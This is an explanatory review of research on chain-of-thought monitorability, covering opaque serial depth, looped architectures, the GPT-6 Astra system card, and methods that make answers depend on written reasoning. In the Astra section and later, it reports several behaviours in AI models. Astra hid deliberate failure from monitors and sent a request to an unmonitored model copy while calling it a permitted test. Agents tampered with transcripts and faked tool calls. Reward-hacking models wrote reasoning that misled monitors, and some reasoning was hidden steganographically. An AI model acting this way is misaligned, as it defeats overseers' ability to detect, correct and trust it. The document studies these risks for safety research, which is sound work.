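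$$52\times 185 + 10\,(165 + 2\log_2 T) + 52 = 11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T.$$

At the model's maximum of about 128,000 tokens, $\log_2 T$ is about 17 and the total is 11,662 steps. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps.

This is an upper limit, because finding the shallowest possible circuit is intractable and a shallower one may exist. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released a program that computes such limits in seconds, while a hand calculation can take hours. Its results are 27% to 29% higher than the hand-computed figures. They used it to suggest that mixture-of-experts models are shallower than dense ones, since it gave a limit of 4,096 for a model with 11 billion active parameters and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. But the first model had 28 layers and was measured on a 512-token text, while Gemma has 48 layers and was measured at its maximum length, so much of the gap comes from these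 differences rather than from the use of experts.

### When the readable step disappears

How much a model can compute between readable tokens varies much more with its design than with its size. In the table below, $L$ is the number of layers, $D$ the length of the vectors, $T$ the number of tokens and $T_{\text{cot}}$ the number of reasoning steps. The last column assumes $L = 60$, $D = 4{,}096$, $T = 131{,}072$ and $T_{\text{cot}} = 10{,}000$. It leaves out constant factors, so its figures are only useful for comparison with each other.

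| Design | Opaque serial depth grows like | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with a written chain of thought | $L(\log T+\log D)$ | 1,740 |
| Recurrent network, passing a hidden state from token to token | $(L+T)\log D$ | 1.6 million |
| Latent chain of thought, feeding the top hidden state back to the bottom | $L\,T_{\text{cot}}(\log T+\log D)$ | 17 million |
| Unreadable memory that persists between conversations | no limit in these terms | – |

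The second row doesn't cover everything called recurrent. Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood, who work on the same measure, note that the popular recurrent layers Mamba and DeltaNets have an equivalent parallel form. Their depth is therefore only moderately greater than a transformer's, even when the software runs them one token at a time.

Text diffusion models, which repeatedly revise a whole passage, count as shallow if each draft is readable and nothing else passes between drafts. Even then, a reader may not be able to tell why the text changed from one draft to the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a draft that reads "The answer is 8" followed by one that reads "The answer is 7".

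### Deciding what counts as readable

The measure is only as good as the choice of readable nodes. Sheffield and colleagues propose a rule under which a node counts if it meets three conditions:

- Pretraining taught the model to produce human-understandable material there, which can include code or images as well as prose.
- The node can output only tokens whose meanings come from that pretraining, apart from a few markers such as "end of text".
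- Nobody has modified the model to treat those tokens as some other kind of data.

They add that, as a consequence, training must not send gradients back through the node. They call the resulting measure NLS depth because nodes rooted in natural language separate the opaque stretches.

The second condition excludes COCONUT, a method from Meta that feeds the model's final hidden state back in as its next input. A thousand such steps multiply the depth by a thousand. It also excludes chains of thought in an invented vocabulary, even though invented tokens carry as few bits as ordinary ones. The third condition excludes text that is only a code for hidden states. Without it, a developer could train a model to translate its hidden states into long passages of text and back, then claim that all its reasoning passes through words.

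A developer can apply the rule before building a model, because it requires knowing only the design, the training recipe and how the model will be run. Testing monitorability directly requires a finished model, and the result depends on which tasks the testers choose and how hard they try to get the model to perform well.

For the same reason, the rule does not depend on what happens to the text later. Reinforcement learning may turn a readable chain of thought into clipped jargon or gibberish, but the tokens still count as readable because they started out as language. Nobody can predict before training how legible the text will stay. Requiring clean English would also encourage developers to train the chain of thought to look clean, which could hide the model's reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues suspect that garbled text is easier to fix in a model whose long reasoning still has to go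 through tokens. That is a reasonable guess, but a low NLS depth still does not guarantee that a monitor will understand the text.

They also count in different units, treating any function of two 32-bit values as one step. By their count, Gemma 3 1B has a depth of at most 1,954, compared with 4,490 by Brown-Cohen and colleagues' method. They therefore recommend reporting a secret model's depth as a multiple of a public model's, with both calculated the same way.

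By this measure, depth has grown slowly. No open model with a written chain of thought exceeds a depth of 17,000. Across open models, depth rises roughly as the fourth root of the number of active parameters. If developers keep increasing training compute fivefold a year, and parameters grow as the square root of compute, depth grows by a factor of $5^{1/8}\approx 1.22$ a year and doubles every three or four years. Looping a model's layers twice can double depth immediately.

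### What a wider channel buys

Developers will keep the bottleneck only if it doesn't cost them much. The best evidence on its price is the full-bandwidth transformer that Wang and colleagues built, which returns each top hidden state to the bottom of the stack along with the sampled token. They combine the two as

$$W^H h_{t-1}\odot\sigma(W^G e_t),$$

where $h_{t-1}$ is the previous position's top hidden state, $e_t$ is the embedding of the token just sampled, and $W^H$ and $W^G$ are learned matrices. The token acts as a set of dials that turn each number in the transformed hidden state up or down.

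This design is difficult to train because each position needs the finished result of the one before, whereas ordinary transformers train quickly by processing every position at once. Wang and colleagues approximate this dependence by running the whole text through the stack two or three times in a quarter of training batches, and once in the rest. On each new pass, every position receives the top hidden state that its left-hand neighbour had on the previous pass. With only one-pass and two-pass batches, the model became unstable when the feedback ran for longer than it had in training. Using three passes in 3% of all batches was enough to keep it stable.

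The table gives percentage scores for instruction-tuned models with 1 billion parameters. The first two tests cover mathematics, and the other two cover programming, with three attempts allowed.

| Test | Standard, 400 billion tokens | Full-bandwidth, 400 billion tokens | Standard, 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.4 | 71.0 | 70.1 |
| MATH-500 | 46.4 | 45.4 | 47.4 |
| HumanEval | 44.9 | 47.2 | 50.0 |
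| MBPP | 40.3 | 40.6 | 41.9 |

The full-bandwidth model's MATH-500 score rises to 48.4 when the model processes the prompt twice before answering. Generating each token takes less than 1% more computation than in a standard model.

The saving in training compute is less impressive. The extra passes raised the compute for 400 billion tokens by a factor of 1.28, or 1.5 in a more intensive version. The resulting models did about as well as standard ones trained on 1.5 times as many tokens, or twice as many on some measures when they processed the prompt more than once. By these figures, a developer who keeps the bottleneck would need between the same amount of training compute and 1.6 times as much to match them. The design is more attractive to a developer who is short of good text or who wants better answers without slower generation. These experiments don't show whether the advantage grows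 with model size, though Wang and colleagues expect it to.

Wang and colleagues' statement that their design adds no depth in the asymptotic sense is compatible with the table of growth rates, because the two count different paths. In any transformer, a chain of dependent steps can run through every token of the answer, so a 1,000-token answer from a 24-layer model like theirs involves up to 24,000 layers of serial computation, with or without their design. In a standard transformer, that chain has to pass through a readable token every 24 layers, whereas in theirs it can run entirely through hidden states while the model produces text alongside. One of their models also tended to write shorter reasoning when it had no worked examples to imitate. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that all this makes a chain of thought harder to monitor, and suggest building monitors that read the hidden states.

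### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and lists this among the main facts about the launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the evidence, much of which concerns what the model can do without writing.

The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra competition mathematics problems and required it to answer immediately. It measured a time horizon of 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol. A model's time horizon is how long humans take to solve problems that the model gets right half the time. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result.

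Astra also has far more control over what it writes in its chain of thought than Sol or the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. When a prompt set a rule for the chain, such as avoiding certain words, Astra followed it in 60.9% of chains between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. When told not to think about a history question, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the right answer.

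OpenAI then tested whether the model could use these abilities to evade monitors:

| What the model had to do | What the monitor saw | Result for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately fail multiple-choice questions on dangerous subjects, and hide it | chain of thought | caught less than 11% of the time (Sol: nearly 100%) |
| Attack a planted target, after a mere mention that a monitor reads its reasoning | chain of thought | caught much less often than without the mention |
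| The same attack | everything, including actions | always caught |
| Solve a long mathematics problem in secret during a programming task | everything, including actions | always caught |

The last row best supports the depth argument. OpenAI chose problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, and the model could not solve them without visible reasoning. Failing a multiple-choice question on purpose takes little computation, so it fits easily within one pass through the layers.

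A model can write out the innocent parts of a harmful task at length and leave only the short, incriminating step unwritten. OpenAI's conclusion that evasion may be largely limited to harmful tasks that need no chain of thought is therefore somewhat too optimistic. In one sabotage test, Astra rerouted a request to an unmonitored copy of a model while doing genuine benchmark work, described the change as a permitted test, and got past a monitor with access to everything.

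When the models were not told to hide anything, most of the decline came from shorter chains of thought, some of them empty. The gap between Astra and Sol closed on several tests when their reasoning was equally long, but it remained on two. In one of these two, a patient's opinion in the prompt shifted Astra's answers to health questions, while its chain of thought contained a reason that sounded independent of that opinion.

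### Architecture or capability

After the reports of looping, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes him as adding that monitorability was getting worse for reasons that don't depend on changes in architecture. The system card is more specific, saying OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought, which rose during reinforcement learning and went along with its ability to work without writing. That statement covers only control, not the ability to solve problems without writing, which extra depth would be expected to affect.

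Sheffield and colleagues think the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant cause. GPT-4 is an old model to compare against, and OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been shallower. If so, a model within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth could be two or three times as deep as its predecessor.

*Think Fast* (Gould, Ward and colleagues, 2026) estimates how long a task models can complete without a chain of thought, called their time horizon. According to the post on Astra's architecture, which draws on that work, a doubling of the time horizon in open models went with 1.3 times as many layers. Going from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes takes about 3.1 doublings, which corresponds to about 2.3 times as many layers ($1.3^{3.1}\approx 2.3$). By this rough calculation, a depth increase of the size Sheffield and colleagues consider possible would be enough to account for the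 whole jump.

This evidence doesn't establish that looping caused the jump in Astra's test score. Open models with more layers also tend to be larger and better in other ways, the post gives the 1.3 figure with little confidence, and repeating the same layers probably helps less than adding new ones. The jump itself is uncertain because the test may have been contaminated. Training could also have raised the score without added depth, by teaching the model to use its existing layers better. Comparing Astra with an otherwise identical model that doesn't loop would do much to settle the dispute.

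If looping makes a model harder to monitor, developers can stop using it, but if the cause is better training, every stronger model will be harder to monitor, whatever its design. Pachocki told reporters that OpenAI would need to extend chain-of-thought monitoring, add monitors that read activations, or get models to write more (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

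### What depth leaves out

Depth measures how many steps a computation must do in sequence, not how many it can do in parallel. If a model writes a thousand full stops before it answers, each one gets its own pass through the layers, and attention can combine the results at the end. The model could use those positions to test a thousand candidate answers at once, while a monitor would see only punctuation. Under Redwood's rule the full stops are readable tokens, and by the formula for Gemma 3 27B, going from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens adds only 20 steps to a depth of more than 11,000. This kind of filler could help with any search that splits into many short pieces, but not with the repeated squaring, where each step needs the result of the previous one.

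The measure also doesn't capture how well a model uses its depth. Two models with identical designs have the same depth, even if one has learned to solve half-hour problems in a single pass and the other can solve only one-minute problems.

The measure can also overstate how much reasoning a model can do. DeepSeek-V4-Pro stands out among open models because each of its 61 layers runs a long, repetitive normalisation twice, which adds 12,200 steps in total. Each run takes in only 16 numbers and uses no learned parameters, so it can't be doing any reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition. They are less willing to dismiss the extra depth of Kimi-K3, which comes from DeltaNet-style layers with learned parameters.

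Researchers disagree on how low the depth has to be. One earlier proposal allowed up to 100,000 serial operations between readable words. Its author estimated that GPT-3 performs about 400, which would leave room for about 250 loops through a model of that depth. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, objects that such limits are far too generous. The circuit complexity experts he consulted agreed that limiting a circuit's depth guarantees little unless the limit is very low. He compares citing a limit in the hundreds to saying that one monitors the chain of thought without giving the error rates.

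The amount of hidden reasoning that would be dangerous may also be small. In a 2026 hacking incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their own transcripts and faked calls to software tools. A model that can do this needs only enough hidden reasoning to fake one tool call convincingly, rather than enough to plan a whole escape in one pass. It can then do the rest of its thinking outside the monitor's view. According to the post on Astra's architecture, twice GPT-4's depth is probably too little for a robust strategy of this kind, but ten or twenty times might be enough. These are guesses, and nobody has tested them on a model of that depth.

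### Asking developers to disclose it

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks AI companies to report roughly how depth is distributed across all their general-purpose models that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Ideally, they would also report the largest depth among the models in real use and the depths of a few representative ones. The reports would cover internal prototypes, because a company can abandon a design more easily before it has built products on it. Outside evaluators would verify the figures, possibly without seeing the designs, since interviews with staff and a whistleblower channel might be enough.

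Companies would also say whether copies of a model exchange hidden states, keep unreadable memories or pass each other stored attention results. Depth is a poor measure of this sharing because a copy can learn a great deal from another's stored attention results while the longest path hardly changes. If the copies are already deeply recurrent, switching from text messages to hidden ones may not increase depth enough to raise concern either. For such cases, Sheffield and colleagues suggest a second figure, the total computation in any group of models that communicate without readable text. This figure would jump if a thousand agents began to exchange hidden states.

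Under the proposal, companies would also test whether prompting or fine-tuning can teach a model to misbehave without showing it in the chain of thought, and would let outsiders examine the unredacted results about every six months. They would publish which designs they regard as risky, what evidence would change their minds, and roughly how much of their research goes into those designs.

Redwood Research concedes that these disclosures would reveal some intellectual property but argues that the public interest outweighs this. Reporting depth as a multiple of a public model's depth reveals little, and Pachocki volunteered such a figure for Astra to correct what he called confused reporting. The share of research spent on new designs is more sensitive, because competitors could infer from it where a company expects progress.

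A single published figure can also mislead. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of the NLS depth paper, pointed out that Pachocki's statement would be true of a model whose number of loops is adjustable and currently set low. Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, trained with an average of 32 loops and could use 64 afterwards. Larger looped models have used fewer loops, with only two in the 20-billion-parameter Loopie, so adding loops may not help larger models. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* makes this comparison in an AI-written literature summary, and its author had not read most of the papers.

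Small design choices, such as what each loop can read, can matter more than the number of loops. If the first loop at one token can read attention results that the last loop stored at an earlier token, information can pass from later loops back to earlier ones. Depth then grows with the length of the text, as it does in a latent chain of thought. A useful disclosure would therefore have to state the greatest depth at which the model could readily run and what each loop is allowed to read.

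## Making the answer depend on the written reasoning

The limit on computation between readable tokens only affects problems that are too long to solve inside the layers. On shorter problems, a model can write out its reasoning and still compute the answer directly from the question, which remains in its context. An overseer would then read text that had no influence on the result.

*Reasoning Theater* (2026) found that a reasoning model can settle on its final answer internally well before its written reasoning shows it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured how much the text affects the answer in models trained by reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers. They cut off the chain of thought after each token, made the model answer immediately, and compared the probability of its eventual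 answer at that point with the probability of the same answer after the full text. If the two match after only a few tokens, the rest of the text contributes nothing to the answer. On 19 of 40 tasks, training a 3-billion-parameter model reduced the text's influence, often to almost nothing. On tasks where the text ended up with little influence, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well.

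Researchers have tried to close this route by deleting the question before the model answers, by masking it, and by rewarding the model for using fewer layers per token.

### Answering from the text alone

Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, delete the question. The model reads it and writes a short chain of thought, and then the same model has to predict the answer from that text alone. The reward is

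$$R=\ln \pi_\theta(\text{answer}\mid \text{text})-\ln \pi'(\text{answer}\mid \text{text}').$$

The first term is the log-probability that the model in training gives to the correct answer. The second is the same quantity for the original model, using its own text for the same question. If the two probabilities are 60% and 15%, the reward is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$.

Gradients can't pass back through sampled tokens, so training samples several chains of thought for each question and reinforces those that score above average. It also adjusts the weights directly to make the answer more probable given the chain of thought. A KL penalty discourages the model from writing very differently from the original, which should keep the chain of thought in ordinary language.

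On sums of fifteen numbers, Llama 3.1 8B at first listed the numbers and gave a wrong total. After training, it wrote out a running total, one addition at a time. Accuracy across the tasks was:

| Task | Before training | Answer from text alone | Answer from text and question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
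| MMLU (many subjects) | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% |
| SVAMP (simpler word problems) | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% |
| Adding fifteen numbers | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| Average | 19.2% | 66.6% | 70.2% |

The last two columns show how much deleting the question lowers the score. The drop averages 3.6 points, but it is 13 points on MMLU and zero on two of the tasks. Some of the gap on GSM8K comes from the training method, since the text-only score was 62.2% when Viteri and colleagues left out the direct adjustment of the weights.

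The gains over the original model are less informative because that model's scores are unusually low. In *CASE*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested a Llama model of the same generation and size without extra training, and it scored 86.2% on ARC-Challenge. Viteri and colleagues allowed only 50 tokens of reasoning on that test.

To check whether the answers depended on the written reasoning, the researchers corrupted it by deleting tokens, replacing characters or cutting off one end. Averaged over these kinds of damage, the text-only model lost more accuracy than the model that could still see the question, by 25 percentage points on ARC, 11 on SVAMP and about 5 on GSM8K. In another test, each model wrote 50 tokens about a Wikipedia passage and then predicted how the passage continued. Corrupting a fifth of those tokens lowered the log-probability of the true continuation by 0.24 nats more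 in the text-only model than in the other model. When all of them were corrupted, the difference was 0.98 nats.

Much of this follows from the design, because a model that can see the question can still use it when its reasoning is damaged. But on addition, the unrestricted model was affected slightly more than the restricted one, presumably because it couldn't add fifteen numbers without writing down the steps. When a task requires written steps, removing the question may do little to make the answer depend more on them.

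Deleting the question also doesn't stop the model from working out the answer while reading the question, then writing that answer down with a plausible justification. Viteri and colleagues argue that this is unlikely because the model can't solve the problem in the time it takes to read the question. Their argument is reasonable for long sums but much less so for ARC-Challenge, where Wang and colleagues replaced their Llama model's reasoning with dots and it still gave the same answer to 86% of questions. Viteri and colleagues accept that their method makes the written reasoning sufficient to produce the answer but doesn't make it a record of how the model reached that answer.

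They also found that, as training went on, Llama's reasoning on GSM8K became more useful to other models, including the much weaker GPT-2. This is good evidence against a private code, which GPT-2 could hardly have deciphered, but weaker evidence of real reasoning, since a plainly stated answer would help GPT-2 too.

### Masking the question

Wang and colleagues keep the question in the context but prevent the answer from attending to it. They first fine-tune the model on four versions of each example:

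- the question, with sound reasoning and the correct answer;
- the same question, with reasoning that leads to a wrong answer, which the model must then give;
- the question with a misleading hint, such as an MIT professor's supposed opinion, followed by sound reasoning and the correct answer;
- sound reasoning and the correct answer, with the question removed.

The model learns to write reasoning only from the first version, but learns to answer from all four. When the trained model generates its answer, a hard mask blocks attention from the answer tokens to the question in every head and layer, though any multiple-choice options stay visible.

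They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks. A combined score for reliance on the reasoning was on average 37% higher than that of the best competing method, with about the same accuracy. The results for Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Easy separate the effects of training and masking:

| Version | Accuracy | Answer changes when dots replace the reasoning | Answer changes when the question changes but the reasoning stays the same |
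|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.2% | 4.2% | 35.8% |
| Training only | 94.6% | 7.8% | 23.0% |
| Mask only | 93.4% | 61.0% | 1.8% |
| Training and mask | 94.4% | 63.6% | 0.2% |
| Training, then answering from the text alone | 93.8% | 37.4% | 20.2% |

The mask accounts for most of the improvement in reliance on the written reasoning, but part of that effect is automatic. When the question is masked and dots replace the reasoning, a model that guessed among four options would change its answer 75% of the time.

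### What passes through the hidden states

Wang and colleagues define reasoning as faithful if the question $z$ makes no difference to the answer $y$ once the text $x$ is fixed:

$$p(y\mid z,x)=p(y\mid x).$$

What they prove about the mask is slightly different:

$$p(y\mid z,h_x)=p(y\mid h_x).$$

Here $h_x$ stands for the hidden states at the reasoning tokens, which the model computed while attending to the question. The mask isn't transitive, so information can still travel from the question to the answer through these states. Suppose the reasoning ends with "and that settles it". The hidden state at "it" can contain the answer "false", and the answer position can retrieve it, though nobody could infer "false" from the words. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the mask doesn't remove information about the question from the hidden states.

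One of their own experiments suggests that the model uses this route. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions, and they normally mask only 80% of each question so that the model can still identify the claim it has to judge. When they masked the whole question, then changed it while keeping the reasoning text fixed, Llama's answer changed in 65% of cases. Random guessing between two options would change it at most half the time, so the new question must have influenced the answer, most likely through the hidden states at the reasoning tokens. On ARC-Easy, where the text usually points to one of the visible options, the same test changed almost no answers.

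Models can use even meaningless text for this kind of computation. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) put the same filler, such as a list of animals, between every question and its answer, so the filler's words contained no information about any particular question. Across 13 leading models and three tasks, filler raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points, though some kinds had no effect or lowered it. In Qwen3-235B, a simple classifier could predict the right answer from hidden states at the filler positions, and it was more accurate with filler that helped the model more. But in one multiplication test, the benefit remained when the filler couldn't attend to the question, so hidden work on the problem can't explain every gain.

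Passing on only the text closes this route, because the model recomputes the hidden states without the question. The text can also carry much less information than the hidden states.

Wang and colleagues tried this with their trained model (the last row of the table) and preferred the mask, because the text-only version scored worse on accuracy and on most tests of reliance. The accuracy gap was 3 questions out of 500 on ARC-Easy and 6 on ARC-Challenge. The reliance scores are hard to interpret. If only the text reaches the answer, a new question can change the answer only by chance or through the answer options, so the 20.2% figure probably reflects random sampling or some feature of the test. For oversight, passing on only the text seems better on tasks like these, because the overseer can read everything the answering step used. On longer tasks, the text would have to restate every detail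 the answer needs.

### Rewarding the model for using fewer layers

Pavlova, Koroliuk and colleagues (2026), in *A transformer architecture alteration to incentivise externalised reasoning*, leave the question visible to the model and try to reduce the hidden computation at each token. They are concerned that when the next word is easy to predict, the model can use the layers it doesn't need for that prediction to prepare later parts of its answer without writing anything down.

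A small exit head added after every fifth layer computes the probability of stopping there. If the model stops, the residual stream at that token position passes unchanged through the remaining layers to the output. Later tokens can still attend to that position, but only to what the model had computed before it stopped.

Training begins by comparing the prediction at each intermediate layer with the final prediction. Where the two are already close, the model learns to stop. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning*, an earlier post on the project, reports how strict this comparison has to be. The tests used a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 28 layers, and GPT-5 graded the coherence of its answers out of 10:

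| Strictness setting | Layers saved | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 22.4% | 1.1 |
| 1.0 | 6.4% | 7.5 |
| 4.0 | 4.6% | 8.5 |
| Original model | 0% | 8.9 |

At the middle setting, the model saves fewer than two layers per token on average. Saving about six makes its writing almost incoherent.

Reinforcement learning then pushes for earlier exits by maximising

$$R_{\text{task}}-\lambda\cdot(\text{average exit layer})-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}},$$

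where the last term keeps the model's writing close to the original. A developer can raise $\lambda$ when oversight matters more than performance, and lower it when performance matters more. Pavlova and colleagues used $\lambda=1.5$ on Qwen3-4B, training it on questions about what characters in a story know. The share of layers used per token fell from 98% to about 95%, with some runs reaching 90%. Accuracy rose from 47% to between 55% and 60%, and coherence stayed slightly below the original model's. Reinforcement learning on a task usually raises accuracy anyway, so the gain doesn't show that stopping early helps.

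A saving of 5% leaves nearly all the hidden computation in place. The penalty also applies to the average, so the model can stop early on easy words and still use every layer on hard ones. Opaque serial depth, which measures the longest run, therefore stays the same. Pavlova and colleagues did not test whether the chain of thought became easier to monitor. The earlier post warns that the model might gain more computing time by writing filler that resembles reasoning, and Baherwani and colleagues' results make that a realistic concern.

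A small model with long reasoning would have shallow computation throughout. The post rejects this option because making up for lost size through reinforcement learning takes far more compute, and because some steps, such as recalling facts, are more efficient inside the model's layers than in text.

### When the answer needs the text but the reader misreads it

Even if one of these methods made every answer depend on the written reasoning, the text could still be useless to an overseer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores legibility, which is whether a person can follow the text, separately from coverage, which is whether the text contains every step needed to reach the answer. A chain of thought in an unfamiliar language can have perfect coverage and no legibility.

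*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak et al.) argues that on hard enough tasks, transformers must use a legible chain of thought as working memory. They need the text because their limited depth restricts how many sequential steps they can compute without it. The further assumption that the text will be legible rests, so far, on models having learned to reason from human writing.

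Even legible text that determines the answer may not reveal what a monitor needs to know. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) splits the information that the reasoning $Z$ shares with the output $O$, given the prompt $X$, into two parts:

$$I(O;Z\mid X)=I(Y;Z\mid X)+I(O;Z\mid X,Y).$$

$Y$ is the property the monitor is meant to detect, such as whether the output cheats. Training can raise the total by increasing only the second part, which is irrelevant to the monitor.

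Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, produced this situation in three models with 20 to 120 billion parameters by rewarding behaviour that contradicted the task. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but the model was rewarded only for exceeding it. The models learned to break the limit every time, sometimes writing three times the permitted length, while their reasoning mostly discussed how to stay within it. Other models learned to favour Gemini's answers when judging between equally good ones, or to write code that passed some tests and failed others. Across the three tasks, a monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the hacks.

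Yan and Hewitt then gave the misleading reasoning from the word-limit task to the original model, which had never learned to break the limit. It wrote overlong answers almost as often as it did when given reasoning that openly stated the goal, because the misleading text listed so many topics that covering them naturally led to a long answer. The text therefore influenced the answer and would have scored well on a test of causal dependence, even though it misled the monitor about the model's behaviour.

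### Pressure to be short or to please

Developers often limit how much a model may write during reinforcement learning, which could favour compressed reasoning. The evidence for this is mostly indirect, and none of the studies below varied a length penalty on its own. A reader commenting on *OpenAI detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* quotes reasoning that drops words such as "the" and "is", and guesses that the model was saving space. In Yan and Hewitt's coding task, some chains of thought shrank to phrases such as "Output code", which give a monitor no information, but no length penalty caused this. Yu and colleagues found that when reasoning grew longer in training, it also tended to influence the answer more and become more useful to a reader.

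A widely cited finding about illegible reasoning has also proved unreliable. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reported that DeepSeek's R1 often mixed nonsense into its reasoning. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* reran the experiment using a different hosting company. The average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3, the share of severely illegible cases fell from 20% to zero, and the model got more answers right. The original author largely accepted that a faulty host had caused much of the effect.

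There is better evidence that rewarding reasoning for looking good is risky. *CoT Monitoring*, from OpenAI, warns that strong pressure on the chain of thought can teach a model to hide its intentions. It suggests that developers accept a "monitorability tax", the performance they give up by not applying that pressure. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025) found that a model penalised for certain reasoning during training can learn to encode that reasoning and still use it to reach its answers.

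Leaving the reasoning out of the reward doesn't fully solve the problem. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways that rewarding safe-looking answers can make the reasoning look safe too. The model may generalise from writing safe-looking answers to writing safe-looking reasoning. Safe-looking reasoning may also make a safe-looking answer more likely, so training reinforces both. This second effect relies on the answer depending on the written reasoning, so methods that strengthen that dependence could make it worse.

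The KL penalty in Markovian training might have a similar side effect. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute, compared two runs in which models learned to exploit a flawed reward. The model trained with a KL penalty wrote reasoning that didn't match its behaviour, while the one trained without it wrote reasoning that openly described what it was doing. This is one preliminary comparison, but a penalty that keeps the text close to the original model's could well preserve innocent wording after the behaviour has changed.

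Developers also sometimes put training pressure on the reasoning by accident. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* discloses that the reward in some training runs depended on the chain of thought. It finds no clear loss of monitorability, but can't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for similar mistakes.

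There are also reasons for optimism. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed instructions about its reasoning, such as to avoid the word "chromosome" when thinking about genetics, only 5% of the time. This lack of control makes it harder for a model to disguise its reasoning, but GPT-6 Astra has much more control, which suggests that this protection is fading. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) found that models have much more trouble reasoning inside innocent-looking text than in an open code, and says that nobody has yet observed a production model reasoning inside innocent-looking text.

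Training can also improve the written reasoning directly. Yu and colleagues added rewards for reasoning that influences the answer and for reasoning from which another model can work out the answer. Both properties improved, and accuracy was no lower than with rewards for answers alone. These rewards wouldn't detect the overlong answers in Yan and Hewitt's experiment, because neither measures whether the reasoning states what the model is being rewarded for.

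Yan and Hewitt address that gap by having a language model describe, from the first training run, what the reward seems to favour. They then train the model again with this description in half of its prompts, so that it learns to mention the real goal even when the description is absent. The monitor caught 85% of hacks, up from 18%, but it also raised more false alarms about correctly trained models. The method also requires a second round of reinforcement learning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) lists many other proposals for keeping reasoning readable and notes that researchers have tested few of them.
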